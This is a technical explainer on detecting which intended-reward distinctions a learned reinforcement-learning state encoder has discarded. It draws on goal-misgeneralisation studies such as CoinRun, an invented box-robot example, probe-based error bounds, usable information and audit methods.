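# Detecting which intended-reward distinctions a learned state representation has discarded

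## How a learned encoder can lose part of a goal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. The agent acts in an environment, and the environment's state is its complete situation at a given moment, including the parts that no sensor picks up. The agent receives an observation of the state, such as a camera picture or a video game frame, and chooses an action. The action changes the state, the agent receives a reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

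A colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, and most of them have no bearing on what an agent should do next. Many agents therefore use an encoder, a learned function that compresses an observation, or a history of observations, into a much shorter vector called the latent state, which the policy takes as input. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car. The encoder can discard the colour of the buildings and the species of the roadside trees, but it must keep the positions and speeds of other vehicles, the traffic lights and the pedestrians. A single still frame does not show how fast a car is moving, so designers often give the encoder several frames at once or use a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step.

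*State Representation Learning for Control* (Lesort, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2018), a survey of robotics work, calls the compressed vector "the state", which is easy to confuse with the situation in the world. It also describes the forward model, a network that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The term "world model" now usually refers to a model of this kind, which lets a planner try out sequences of actions without carrying them out. The planner, the policy and the reward model (a network that estimates how much reward a situation is worth) may all receive only the encoder's output. In that case, if the encoder gives two situations the same latent state, each component must respond to both in the same way, however well it works otherwise.

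### Grouping states

The theory of such compression predates the neural networks that now do it. A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state of the original problem, called a ground state, to one of a smaller set of abstract states. Two ground states s₁ and s₂ are grouped together when φ(s₁) = φ(s₂). *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a grid where only the agent's y coordinate matters to the task. There, φ can keep y and discard x, so all the cells in a row map to the same abstract state.

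The gain from grouping states can be enormous. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, mention a robot that picks up and puts down objects, where the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects. Ten objects with ten possible places each make ten billion arrangements. No agent will visit them all, so it has to apply what it learned in one arrangement to similar ones, and grouping is one way to do that.

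Abel and colleagues define the reward of an abstract state as a weighted average of the rewards of the ground states grouped into it, with weights that sum to one. The average is exact if all those ground states have the same reward. Otherwise, it is wrong for some of them, and the abstract problem no longer contains the information needed to correct it.

How much the error matters depends on how different the grouped states are. The value of an action is the expected discounted reward from taking it and then acting optimally. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and φ only groups states whose action values differ by at most ε for every action. Abel and colleagues prove that the best policy for the grouped problem then loses at most 2ε/(1−γ)² in the original problem, so it loses nothing when ε = 0. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible value is 10. The bound is 2 at ε = 0.01, but at ε = 0.05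 it reaches 10 and no longer rules out any loss.

The theorem's guarantee covers only the reward function used to compute its values. Suppose the designers of the grid task decide that the agent should also end up in the left-hand column. The map that kept only y was harmless before, but now it merges cells they want with cells they don't. A learned encoder has the same limitation, except that nobody wrote down its map. For a learned encoder, "relevant" means relevant to whatever the training process measured.

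### Training reward and intended reward

The training reward is the set of numbers the agent received during training. The intended reward is the function the designers want pursued, and it also assigns values to situations that never came up in training. A mistake in the reward code can make the two differ, but they can also differ when the code is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) separates these cases using three objectives: the ideal objective the designers have in mind, the design objective they write down, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. An error in the code makes the design objective differ from the ideal one. In goal misgeneralisation, the revealed objective differs from the design objective, because a capable agent pursues something that agreed with the reward throughout training but disagrees with it later.

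A proxy is a feature or goal that coincides with the intended one in training but can differ from it afterwards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) says that a training level fails to distinguish the proxy from the true goal if every policy that is optimal for the proxy in that level is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level gives the agent no reason to abandon the proxy.

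A few training levels that distinguish the two goals may not be enough, either. If the return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels separate the goals, an agent that pursues the proxy on every level falls short of the best possible average return by at most α. Real training stops near the optimum, say within ε of it, so if α is no larger than ε, training may stop at the proxy-pursuing policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove only that this is possible. Whether it happens depends on which policies are easiest for the network and algorithm to learn, which their theorem doesn't cover.

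### CoinRun

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022, first circulated in 2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the level, and there was no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random accessible places in new levels.

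The agent still ran, jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. The reward function was correct throughout. However, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had earned the same rewards on every training level, and the agent had learned something closer to the second goal.

The agent could be heading for the wall where the coin used to be, or simply moving right. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

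Counting collected coins is a poor measure of such behaviour, because a moved coin often lies on the agent's route. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, even though it did not seek the coin out. A more useful measure compares the agent with one that cannot see the coin. Shah and colleagues made this comparison in their 2022 replication, which used a different training algorithm and added a recurrent memory to the network. They averaged over ten training runs and tested each on 1,000 episodes. Making the coin invisible left the standard agent's rewards nearly the same, so it most likely ran into the coins it collected by chance. Langosco and colleagues had computed a similar baseline, and their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have. Perhaps the coin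 had some influence on their agent, though not enough to change its general course.

Both teams also varied the coin's position in training, and small variations had a large effect. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the test levels, and more randomisation reduced the misses further. Shah and colleagues drew the coin's position from three points in the rightmost 20% of the level, spaced a tenth of the level's length apart, and the resulting agent collected coins anywhere in the level.

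The 2% figure may not hold in other environments. Langosco and colleagues took a maze where the cheese had always been in the upper right corner and let it appear in a gradually larger region around that corner. The agent kept using location as its proxy until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later tested much smaller shares of levels that distinguish the two goals, using three grid worlds of their own. With ordinary training, the wrong goal persisted in two of them until about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals, while about 1% was enough in the third.

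It is also hard for a designer to predict which of two coinciding features an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually followed colour rather than shape, choosing the gem in 89% of the trials that counted. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a far larger experiment of this type, with 108 agents and 276 pairs of objects, and found that shape tends to influence the choice more strongly than colour. The two studies used different networks, objects and training, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

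These results describe behaviour and do not show whether the encoder lost the coin. Imagine two agents that both run past it. In one, the encoder maps a level with a coin on the nearby platform and the same level without it to the same latent state. In the other, the latent state records the coin, but the policy gives it no weight. Their scores could be identical on every test above, yet retraining only the policy could fix the second agent but not the first. The experiments with varied coin positions do not settle which case applies, because the researchers trained those agents, including their encoders, on levels where the coin's position varied. Determining whether a CoinRun agent's latent state contains the coin requires measurements inside the network.

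### A constructed example: the box robot

CoinRun is too complicated for working through definitions, so here is a simpler, invented example whose numbers are only illustrative. A warehouse robot puts boxes on a shelf. The designers' intended reward is 1 for a sealed box on the shelf and 0 for an open one. Every box in training was sealed. In deployment, 10% of the boxes are open, and the robot's camera shows the lid clearly enough that a person could tell from the image.

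During training, the robot received a reward of 1 each time it shelved a box. It would have received the same rewards at the same times whether the reward code inspected the lid or just counted boxes on the shelf. The proxy is "a box is on the shelf", and the share of what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call distinguishing levels was exactly zero.

The usual ways of training an encoder, several of which Lesort and colleagues list, didn't require it to record the lid either. One trains the encoder to supply what a second network needs to redraw the observation, but when every lid is closed, that network can draw a closed lid without information from the encoder. Another trains it to help predict the next latent state, but the lids never changed. A third trains it to help infer which action led from one observation to the next, and a lid that is always closed doesn't help with that. Training it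 to predict the reward doesn't help, because the training reward never depended on the lid.

Suppose the encoder gives a shelved sealed box and a shelved open box the same latent state. This is a merge, because two states that can be told apart from the observations have become one for everything downstream. (A near-merge, where the two latent states differ too little for a given reader to separate them, may do the same damage.) The sealed box is worth 1 and the open box 0, but a reward model that reads only the latent state must give both the same number. Under the weighted average of Abel and colleagues, the merged state is worth 1 with the weights from training, but 0.9 if the robot shelves boxes as they come in deployment.

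The loss affects the robot's behavior when it has to choose between boxes. Suppose it has time to shelve one more box and can reach two, one sealed and one open. A planner uses the world model to compare shelving the sealed box with shelving the open one. Both plans end in the same latent state, so they get the same score. If they take the same effort, the planner has no basis for choosing the sealed box, and if the open box is slightly nearer, it picks the open one.

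However, the encoder may not have merged open and closed boxes. Training gave it no reason to record the lid, but it may have learned to represent edges and shadows for gripping, and an open flap might alter those enough to change the latent state. The encoder saw no open boxes in training, so the robot could have earned the same perfect training score whether or not the encoder merged the two.

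## Telling lost information from information that is hard to read or unused

Suppose the box robot shelves open boxes as readily as sealed ones. The fault can lie in four places between the camera and the action, and each needs a different repair. Watching the robot doesn't reveal which place is at fault. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how world models fail, also treats the observations and the internal state as separate stages, because separating them exposes information that was lost between them.

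### Four findings

The distinction may be absent from the observation. If the camera hangs so low that the lids are out of view, sealed and open boxes produce the same pictures, and no encoder could tell them apart. In that case, the designers need a different camera or another sensor. When the encoder takes a history of observations, the distinction is present if the lid was visible earlier in that history, even if it is out of view now.

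In the example, though, the picture does show the lid, so if the encoder gives both boxes the same latent state, it has removed the distinction. Retraining the policy, planner or reward model that takes this state as input won't restore the distinction. The designers have to retrain the encoder or give that component some other access to the picture.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes a loss of this kind that does no harm in training. An agent in a corridor of seven cells must collect a key at one end and then open a door at the other. It observes its location and whether it holds the key. In training it always starts near the key and collects it first, so it holds the key whenever it gets near the door. A representation that keeps only the agent's location is therefore good enough for training. But if an agent with this representation starts next to the door, it tries to open the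 door without the key.

Another possibility is that the latent state holds the distinction in a form that the reader cannot extract. An open flap might change forty coordinates by small amounts, in a pattern that depends on the box's size, colour and angle. A large network could learn to recognise this pattern, but a linear reward model could not. Whether the distinction is readable therefore depends on the kind of reader, and a more capable reader may recover it without any change to the encoder.

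Finally, the network that reads the representation may be able to extract the distinction but not use it. The robot's policy network might need only slightly different weights to respond to an open lid, but training on closed lids never produced them. Probing experiments have found such unused information in real networks. Retraining the policy on episodes in which open boxes earn nothing is enough to correct this.

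The last two findings are easy to confuse because both leave the robot's behaviour unchanged. A distinction is unreadable if the reader could not learn any weights that extract it. It is unused if the reader could learn such weights but its present ones don't extract it.

More than one finding can apply to the same robot. Glare might hide some lids from the camera while the encoder removes others. By the data-processing inequality, later stages cannot recover information lost at an earlier one. *Beyond Blackwell* (Van Rooyen, 2026) states this result in terms of decisions. Adding noise to an observation cannot lower the smallest average loss a decision-maker can achieve with it, because someone with the original observation could always add the noise themselves and then decide in the same way. The same holds for an encoder, whether or not it is random, so an ideal planner that reads latent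 states never does better than an ideal planner that reads the pictures.

### The unavoidable error

To separate a removed distinction from an unreadable one, an auditor needs a measure that doesn't depend on any reader's skill. Let R be the intended reward and Z the latent state. Both vary from situation to situation, so the measure also needs a distribution of situations, such as the mix of boxes expected in deployment. Several situations may share a latent state. E[R|Z] is their average reward and Var(R|Z) is the variance of their rewards. The unavoidable error U is the average of this variance over all latent states:

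U = E[Var(R|Z)]

This is the lowest mean squared error that any predictor of R from Z can achieve. Györfi, Linder and Walk (2024) call it the residual variance in *Distribution-free tests for lossless feature selection in classification and regression*.

For the box robot, R is the intended reward that results from shelving the box in view, rather than the immediate reward. While a box is still in the gripper, the immediate intended reward is 0 whether the lid is open or closed. Merging the two states would therefore add nothing to a U computed from immediate rewards, although the difference matters as soon as the robot shelves the box. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) gives a minimal example with a chain of three states, in which the agent earns a reward only by staying in the last one. Neither of the first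 two states gives a reward, but if an encoder merges them, its representation can't be used to predict correctly when the reward will arrive.

If 10% of the boxes are open and a full merge gives every box the same latent state, the best prediction is the average reward, 0.9. This prediction is off by 0.1 for sealed boxes and 0.9 for open ones, so the mean squared error is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, which equals the reward's variance, 0.1 × 0.9. For an encoder that preserves whether the lid is open, U is 0.

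Nobody can compute U directly for a real encoder, but a probe (a small model that learns to predict a feature from frozen latent states) bounds it from above. Write f(Z) for the probe's prediction and m(Z) for the average E[R|Z]. The probe's error has two parts:

R − f(Z) = [R − m(Z)] + [m(Z) − f(Z)]

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus a cross term. Among situations with the same latent state, the second part is constant and the first averages to zero, so the cross term averages to zero as well. That leaves

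E[(R − f(Z))²] = U + E[(m(Z) − f(Z))²]

The last term cannot be negative, so the expected test error of any probe is at least U. If a probe's expected error on new boxes is 0.01, the encoder cannot have merged all the open boxes with the sealed ones. An error of 0.09 is much less informative, because either the encoder discarded the information about the lid or the probe was too weak to read it.

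The bound holds for the expected error, but a small test set can be misleading. A random set of 20 boxes has a 12% chance of containing no open box, and on such a set a probe that always outputs 1 gets a perfect score.

Merged pairs bound U from below. Suppose two kinds of situation share a latent state, with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and rewards r₁ and r₂. Any reader must make the same prediction c for both, so together they contribute p₁(r₁ − c)² + p₂(r₂ − c)² to its mean squared error. The best c is the weighted average of the two rewards, which makes the contribution

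p₁p₂(r₁ − r₂)² / (p₁ + p₂)

Since no reader can do better, U is at least this large. The contributions of several pairs can be added if no situation belongs to more than one pair. For the full merge, the formula again gives 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 / 1 = 0.09. If the auditor can show the merge only for open boxes whose flaps lie flat, which are 2% of all boxes, the lower bound falls to 0.9 × 0.02 / 0.92, or about 0.02. If a probe has an expected error of 0.03, U is between about 0.02 and 0.03, so the encoder has lost part of the distinction but kept most of it.

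A single merged pair of pictures proves that the encoder can confuse an open box with a sealed one. But any exact picture is very unlikely to appear, so the pair adds almost nothing to the bound. To get a useful bound, the auditor has to show that the encoder merges open and sealed boxes across a whole kind of box.

The data distribution matters just as much. On the training boxes R is always 1, so U is 0 for every encoder, even one that discards all information about the lid. Detecting the loss requires data that include open boxes.

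The camera can also make U greater than zero. In *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures*, Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder (2025) study how much the smallest achievable expected loss rises when a degraded observation replaces the original. For squared error and an original observation X, this increase is E[Var(R|Z)] − E[Var(R|X)], which is never negative. Suppose glare hides the lid in 20% of the pictures, regardless of whether the box is open. Predictions from the raw pictures then have an unavoidable error of 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018. If the encoder merges all the boxes, U is 0.09, of which 0.018 is due to the glare and the other 0.072 to the encoder.

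In practice, the auditor has only bounds on both terms. The usual comparison is with a recovery reference, which measures how well a network can predict the same feature from the raw observations. The reference error is an upper bound on E[Var(R|X)] and a probe's error is an upper bound on U, so the difference between them does not bound the encoder's contribution to U. Subtracting the reference error from a lower bound on U does give a lower bound on that contribution. If merged pairs show that U is at least 0.09 and the reference error is 0.02, the encoder must account for at least 0.07.

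Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023) present a direct test for lost information in *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference*. They call a transformation universally lossless if replacing the original data with the transformed data never raises the minimum risk, whatever the loss function. They prove that this is true exactly when the original data add no information about the target beyond what the transformed data provide. Under a mild smoothness condition, their test makes only finitely many mistakes as the sample grows. But the test divides the space of observations, transformed values and targets into cubes, and the guarantee requires the number of samples to grow faster than the number of cubes. For an image of 49,152 numbers, a latent state of 32 numbers and a single reward, splitting each number's range in two produces 2^49,185 cubes.

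The 2024 test by Györfi and colleagues scales much better because it uses nearest neighbours to estimate the difference between the two minimum risks without estimating each risk separately. It covers only the simple case where the "encoder" keeps some of the input numbers and drops the rest. The test accepts that nothing was lost if the estimated difference is at most (log n)/√n for n samples. With natural logarithms, this threshold is about 0.092 for 10,000 samples and 0.036 for 100,000. A full merge raises the box robot's squared error by 0.09, so with 10,000 samples the test could easily accept an encoder that had removed the lid.

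### Latent states that differ by very little

A latent state is usually a vector of real numbers, and two different pictures rarely produce exactly the same one. If an encoder never maps two inputs to the same vector, as researchers have proved for a standard class of language models, each latent state comes from a single picture. If the picture also determines R, then R has no variance within any latent state, and U is 0. *An RKHS Approach to Estimation with Sparsity Constraints* (2013) describes an invertible transformation as a relabelling of the data that neither gains nor loses information. *Le Cam meets LeCun* (2014) shows that data that differ only by such a relabelling are equally useful for decisions, under every loss function and for every set of actions.

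Both results assume a reader that can compute anything. Suppose the encoder stores the lid's state in the ninth decimal place of one coordinate, as 0.300000000 for a sealed box and 0.300000001 for an open one. U is 0, but a planner that uses 32-bit numbers rounds both values to the same one. Exact equality of latent states is therefore the wrong test for a merge. The auditor should specify either a noise level or a class of readers.

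The auditor sets a noise level by adding random noise with standard deviation σ to the latent state, then asks what the best possible reader could still recover. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and half the boxes are open. All the sealed boxes share one latent state, and all the open boxes share another at distance Δ from it. The reader's best guess is whichever of the two states is nearer to the noisy one. This guess is wrong about 48% of the time if Δ is a tenth of σ, 31% if Δ equals σ, and 2% if Δ is four times σ.

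The noise should represent errors in the reader's input. A planner, for example, reads latent states predicted by the world model, so the typical size of the prediction errors is a sensible σ. How easily a reader can separate two states depends on the distance between them relative to the noise, so a σ chosen without regard to the encoder's scale is meaningless. Multiplying every coordinate by 1,000 multiplies Δ by 1,000 without adding any information.

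### Usable information

The alternative is to count only the information that a specified set of readers can extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with intercepted encrypted messages. In classical information theory, the messages carry a great deal of information about the sender's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but someone who can't break the cipher learns nothing from them.

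Xu and colleagues define usable information relative to a class V of predictors. A predictor assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Let H_V(R) be the smallest expected loss that a predictor in V can achieve without any input, and H_V(R|Z) the smallest it can achieve when it receives Z. The usable information is the improvement:

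I_V(Z → R) = H_V(R) − H_V(R|Z)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues also consider a much smaller class, in which each predictor outputs a normal distribution with a particular fixed variance, centred on a linear function of Z. Usable information then equals the variance of R multiplied by the share of it that the best linear regression explains. This is how much the mean squared error of linear prediction drops when the latent state is available.

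A representation can retain all the information about a distinction even when a linear reader can use none of it. Suppose the encoder stores the lid in two coordinates, each either +1 or −1, whose signs agree for a sealed box and differ for an open one. Each of the two agreeing combinations occurs in 45% of boxes, and each of the two differing combinations in 5%. Neither coordinate is correlated with the lid, so the best linear reader gives both zero weight and always predicts 0.9. Its error is 0.09, and its usable information is 0. The product of the coordinates is +1 for every sealed box and −1 for every open one, so a reader that can multiply them predicts R perfectly, and its usable information is 0.09.

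Appending the product to the latent state as a third coordinate makes the linear reader perfect too. The product adds no information in the classical sense, because it can be computed from the other two coordinates. As Xu and colleagues emphasise, computation can increase usable information, so the data-processing inequality does not apply to it. Comparisons between encoders also depend on the reader. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) point out in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that two representations can be distinct for a rigid reader but identical for a more expressive one. The latent states with and without the third coordinate are an example.

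An experiment by Xu and colleagues also shows why one failed probe doesn't prove removal. They tested whether encoders trained to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks also hid it from other families. On three datasets, the encoders hid the attribute well from the family they were trained against, but other families usually extracted more. An auditor who had used only the original family would have concluded that the attribute was gone. Those encoders were trained to conceal the attribute, whereas nothing in the box robot's training rewarded it for hiding the lid, so its representation is less likely to hide the lid from one specific family of probes. Information can still end up in a form that is hard to extract by accident.

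The right choice of V depends on the question. To find out whether the robot's reward model could respond to the lid, V should contain the functions that a reward model of the same architecture could learn. A much larger class is better for finding out whether the encoder kept any information about the lid. If a linear probe succeeds, a larger network that can also compute linear functions can predict at least as well, but a large network's success doesn't show that a linear probe would succeed. Larger classes also need more data. In the bound that Xu and colleagues prove, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, but it is greater for more flexible classes.

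None of these quantities measures whether the current reader uses the information it could extract. To test that, the auditor has to change the lid and see whether the output changes. The distinction is unused if the current reward model gives both boxes the same score but a retrained copy of the same architecture can tell them apart from the same latent states.

### What a merge costs

Squared error measures how badly a reader predicts the intended reward, but the reward the robot loses depends on what it could have done with the information. Suppose the robot can either place each box directly on the shelf or reseal it first. Placing it directly earns 1 if the box is sealed and 0 if it is open. Resealing it first earns 0.8 either way, because that takes time and tape.

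If 10% of boxes are open, a robot that sees the lid places the sealed boxes and reseals the open ones, earning an average reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 per box. After a full merge, the robot has to treat all boxes alike. It earns an average of 0.90 if it always places and 0.80 if it always reseals, so its best policy is to always place, which earns 0.08 less per box than before the merge.

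Van Rooyen gives the general form of the two figures in terms of losses. With full information, the decision-maker picks the best action for each state, and the figure is the average of the resulting losses. A decision-maker with no information must use one action for every state, so it picks the one with the lowest average loss. If the representation merges only some of the states, the result falls between these two figures.

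| Share of open boxes | Robot that sees the lid | Best blind policy | Robot that always places | Cost of the merge | Unavoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The merge loses the most reward when 20% of the boxes are open, because placing and resealing are then equally good for a robot that can't see the lid. At 50%, the unavoidable error is larger but less reward is lost, because resealing everything is a decent policy when half the boxes are open. The unavoidable error is therefore a poor guide to which merges lose the most reward. If the robot's only option were placing, the merge would lose no reward at any share of open boxes, because seeing the lid wouldn't change what the robot did.

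The 50% row also shows how much of the loss comes from the encoder and how much from the policy. A robot that learned to place every box and still does so earns 0.50, which is 0.40 less than a robot that sees the lid. The encoder's merge accounts for only 0.10 of that gap. The other 0.30 comes from a policy that no longer suits the boxes, and the designers could recover it by ordering the robot to reseal everything. The robot could not tell from its latent states that it should do this, because those states are the same whatever share of the boxes is open.

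When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average loss per box from a merge cannot exceed the share of open boxes. A blind robot can treat every box as sealed, which is right for the sealed ones and loses at most 1 on each of the others. Losing a rare distinction then does little harm, but only because no single mistake is very bad. With 1% open boxes, the loss is 0.008 per box. If an open box on the shelf spilled chemicals and counted as −50, a blind robot would have to reseal everything, and the loss would be 0.198 per box, about 25 times as much.

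Rules about acceptable behaviour can also increase the reward lost by discarding a distinction. Van Rooyen compares two noisy reports of the same label for people from two groups. One is equally noisy for both groups, and the other is perfect for one group and twice as noisy for the other. In his example, the two reports allow the same minimum risk when any decision rule is permitted. Under a fairness rule that requires equal error rates for both groups, the uneven report is no more useful than having no data. For the box robot, suppose the designers forbid shelving an open box. When 10% of boxes are open, a robot that sees the lid already complies and still earns 0.98 per box. A robot that can't see the lid can comply only by resealing every box, which earns 0.80, so the merge now reduces reward by 0.18 per box.

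## Choosing the distinctions and states to test

An auditor can work out how much it matters that a representation has discarded information about the lid only if someone has thought to consider the lid. An audit therefore starts with a written list of everything the intended reward depends on. Each entry should name a difference concrete enough for someone to produce both sides of it, such as "flap raised by at least two centimetres". "Box in good condition" is too vague. Each entry should also include the moment at which the difference matters, since a box in the gripper and a box on the shelf are separate states to test.

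### Ranking the list

The next step is to check how each feature varied during training. If the training reward changed with the feature, training penalised an encoder that lost it. If the feature varied without affecting the reward, the training data contained examples of it, but the encoder may not have needed to represent it. If the feature always coincided with a proxy, as the coin did with the right-hand end of the level, encoding the proxy was enough. In the most extreme case, the feature never varied, as with the lid.

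These judgements need supporting data. If the auditor labels 3,000 randomly chosen training frames and finds no open box, the true share of frames with an open box could still be about 0.1%, because the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval after n frames without a case is roughly 3/n. For a suspected proxy, the auditor counts how often the proxy and the goal feature disagree. A few disagreements aren't enough to rule out the proxy, since an agent can still learn the wrong goal when a small share of levels distinguish it from the intended one.

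The auditor then ranks the entries by how much true return a merge would lose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than C. The ranking should use this loss rather than frequency, because missing a rare distinction can still cause a large loss, as with open boxes that spill chemicals.

The distinctions to test first are those whose loss would be seriously harmful and that training did little to preserve. A distinction whose loss would be extremely harmful deserves a quick check even if the training reward tracked it.

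### Who supplies the list

The designers are the obvious people to start with because they know the reward code and the training data. But they can leave out things they take for granted. If every box they saw was sealed, they may not have mentioned this when they described the task.

Warehouse staff would immediately mention open flaps, wet cardboard and boxes that rattle. However, they may leave out things they do without thinking, such as pushing a flap down before shelving a box. They may also name features that no camera can record, in which case the problem is the sensor and not the encoder.

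Incident records show how often failures happened and how much harm they caused, so they are useful for ranking distinctions. But they cover only failures that have already happened and that someone noticed and recorded. For example, a warehouse where staff close box flaps by hand has no record of open boxes causing trouble, because the trouble starts only when a robot takes over the work.

A more mechanical method is to write several reward functions that all fit the training data and search for states where they disagree. For example, "a box is on the shelf" and "a sealed box is on the shelf" agree on every training frame if all the shelved boxes were sealed, but disagree when an open box is on the shelf. The search can only find differences among the candidates included. If the candidates are learned reward models, they should take raw observations or the simulator's variables as input,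 because models that use the audited encoder's latent states will agree exactly where the encoder has discarded a distinction.

Even all these sources together will miss distinctions that nobody thought to list, which call for a different kind of search.

### What reward-based training and reconstruction protect

For features that did vary in training, the encoder's training objective suggests where to look first. An encoder trained only on rewards may discard anything that doesn't affect them. *Learning Task-relevant Representations for Generalization via Characteristic Functions of Reward Sequence Distributions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trains an encoder whose output a second network uses to predict the distribution of the next T rewards, given a sequence of T actions. Two observations can share a latent state if they lead to the same rewards under every sequence of T actions.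 This is useful when they differ only in the background, but it can also discard a feature that affects the intended reward but not the training rewards.

The horizon T, which Yang and colleagues set to five steps, also matters. If the robot sees a box eight steps before shelving it, the lid can't affect any reward in the next five steps, even if the reward code inspects lids. Yang and colleagues prove that the value achievable from such latent states falls short of the optimum by at most 2γᵀr̄/(1−γ), where r̄ is a bound on the size of a reward. For T = 5, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 11.8. The largest possible value is 10, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible shortfall.

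Bisimulation is a stricter rule for grouping states. It allows two histories of observations to share a group only if, under every action, they give the same immediate rewards and lead to the same groups of later histories with the same probabilities. An encoder that merges as much as this rule allows keeps everything that matters to the training reward but may lose a great deal that matters to another reward. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* that their method discards whatever doesn't influence the reward, so designers who change the reward have to retrain the encoder. In an experiment in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026), the bisimulation representation became much less sensitive to the coordinate y when the researchers replaced a reward that depended on both x and y with one that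 depended only on x.

Whether bisimulation should keep track of whether the lid is open or sealed depends on the reward code. If the code only counts boxes on the shelf, open and sealed boxes are equivalent, and the ideal encoder merges them. If the code checks the lid, they are not equivalent, but no training example shows this. Freed and colleagues prove that the best solutions of their objective satisfy the bisimulation rule, but they assume that the training data cover all histories and actions.

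An auditor should read the loss function that the developers actually used, because the name "bisimulation" isn't enough to establish what an encoder keeps. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) notes that the classical bisimulation distance collapses under sparse rewards, where most pairs of states have the same immediate reward. In *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), the reward-prediction loss fell to almost zero early in training and had a negligible influence on the representation, so the researchers dropped it from their main experiments.

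Training an encoder to reconstruct observations preserves whatever changes the image, whether or not it is relevant. Freed and colleagues used a robot-arm task with 88 indoor scenes as backgrounds and found each latent state's nearest neighbours among frames from other episodes. For DreamerV3, a world model trained by reconstruction, 40.9% of the neighbours had the same background as the original frame, compared with 8.0% for their own encoder and about 1.1% expected for an encoder unaffected by the background. Reconstruction is therefore relatively unlikely to discard features that varied visibly in training, though it may use much of the latent state to encode the background.

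### When predicting states or actions is enough

Other objectives use no rewards, but this does not guarantee that they serve any reward equally well. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) shows that one common objective does and two others do not.

A representation is π\*-sufficient for a set of reward functions if any two states with the same representation also have the same optimal policy, for every reward function in the set. It is Q\*-sufficient if any two such states have the same optimal value for every action. Q\*-sufficiency is the stronger condition, and it guarantees that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values, converges to the optimal policy when it runs on the latent states. With π\*-sufficiency alone, the latent states can express the optimal policy, but Q-learning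 may not find it. An objective is sufficient only if every representation that maximises it is sufficient.

The objectives are all forms of mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), which is the drop in uncertainty about X from learning Y. Uncertainty here means entropy, H. With Z for the latent state and A for the action, they are:

- forward information, I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ)
- state-only information, I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ)
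- inverse information, I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ | Zₜ)

Rakelly and colleagues prove that forward information is sufficient for every reward that depends only on the state, provided the data cover all states and actions.

The counterexample for state-only information has four states and two equally likely actions. The agent can reach the rewarding state s₂ from s₀ and s₃, but only by taking a different action in each. Without knowledge of the action, s₀ and s₃ give identical predictions about the next state, so an encoder can merge them without lowering the objective. The information can be calculated by assuming that the other action leads to s₁, and that s₁ and s₂ each lead back to s₀ or s₃ with equal probability. With all four states separate, the next state has 2 bits of entropy, and knowing the current state removes 1 bit. After the merge, the entropy is 1.5 bits and knowing the current state leaves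 0.5 bits, so the information is still 1 bit. Forward information falls from 2 bits to 1, so that objective penalises the merge. An agent that planned with the merged states earned half the optimal return.

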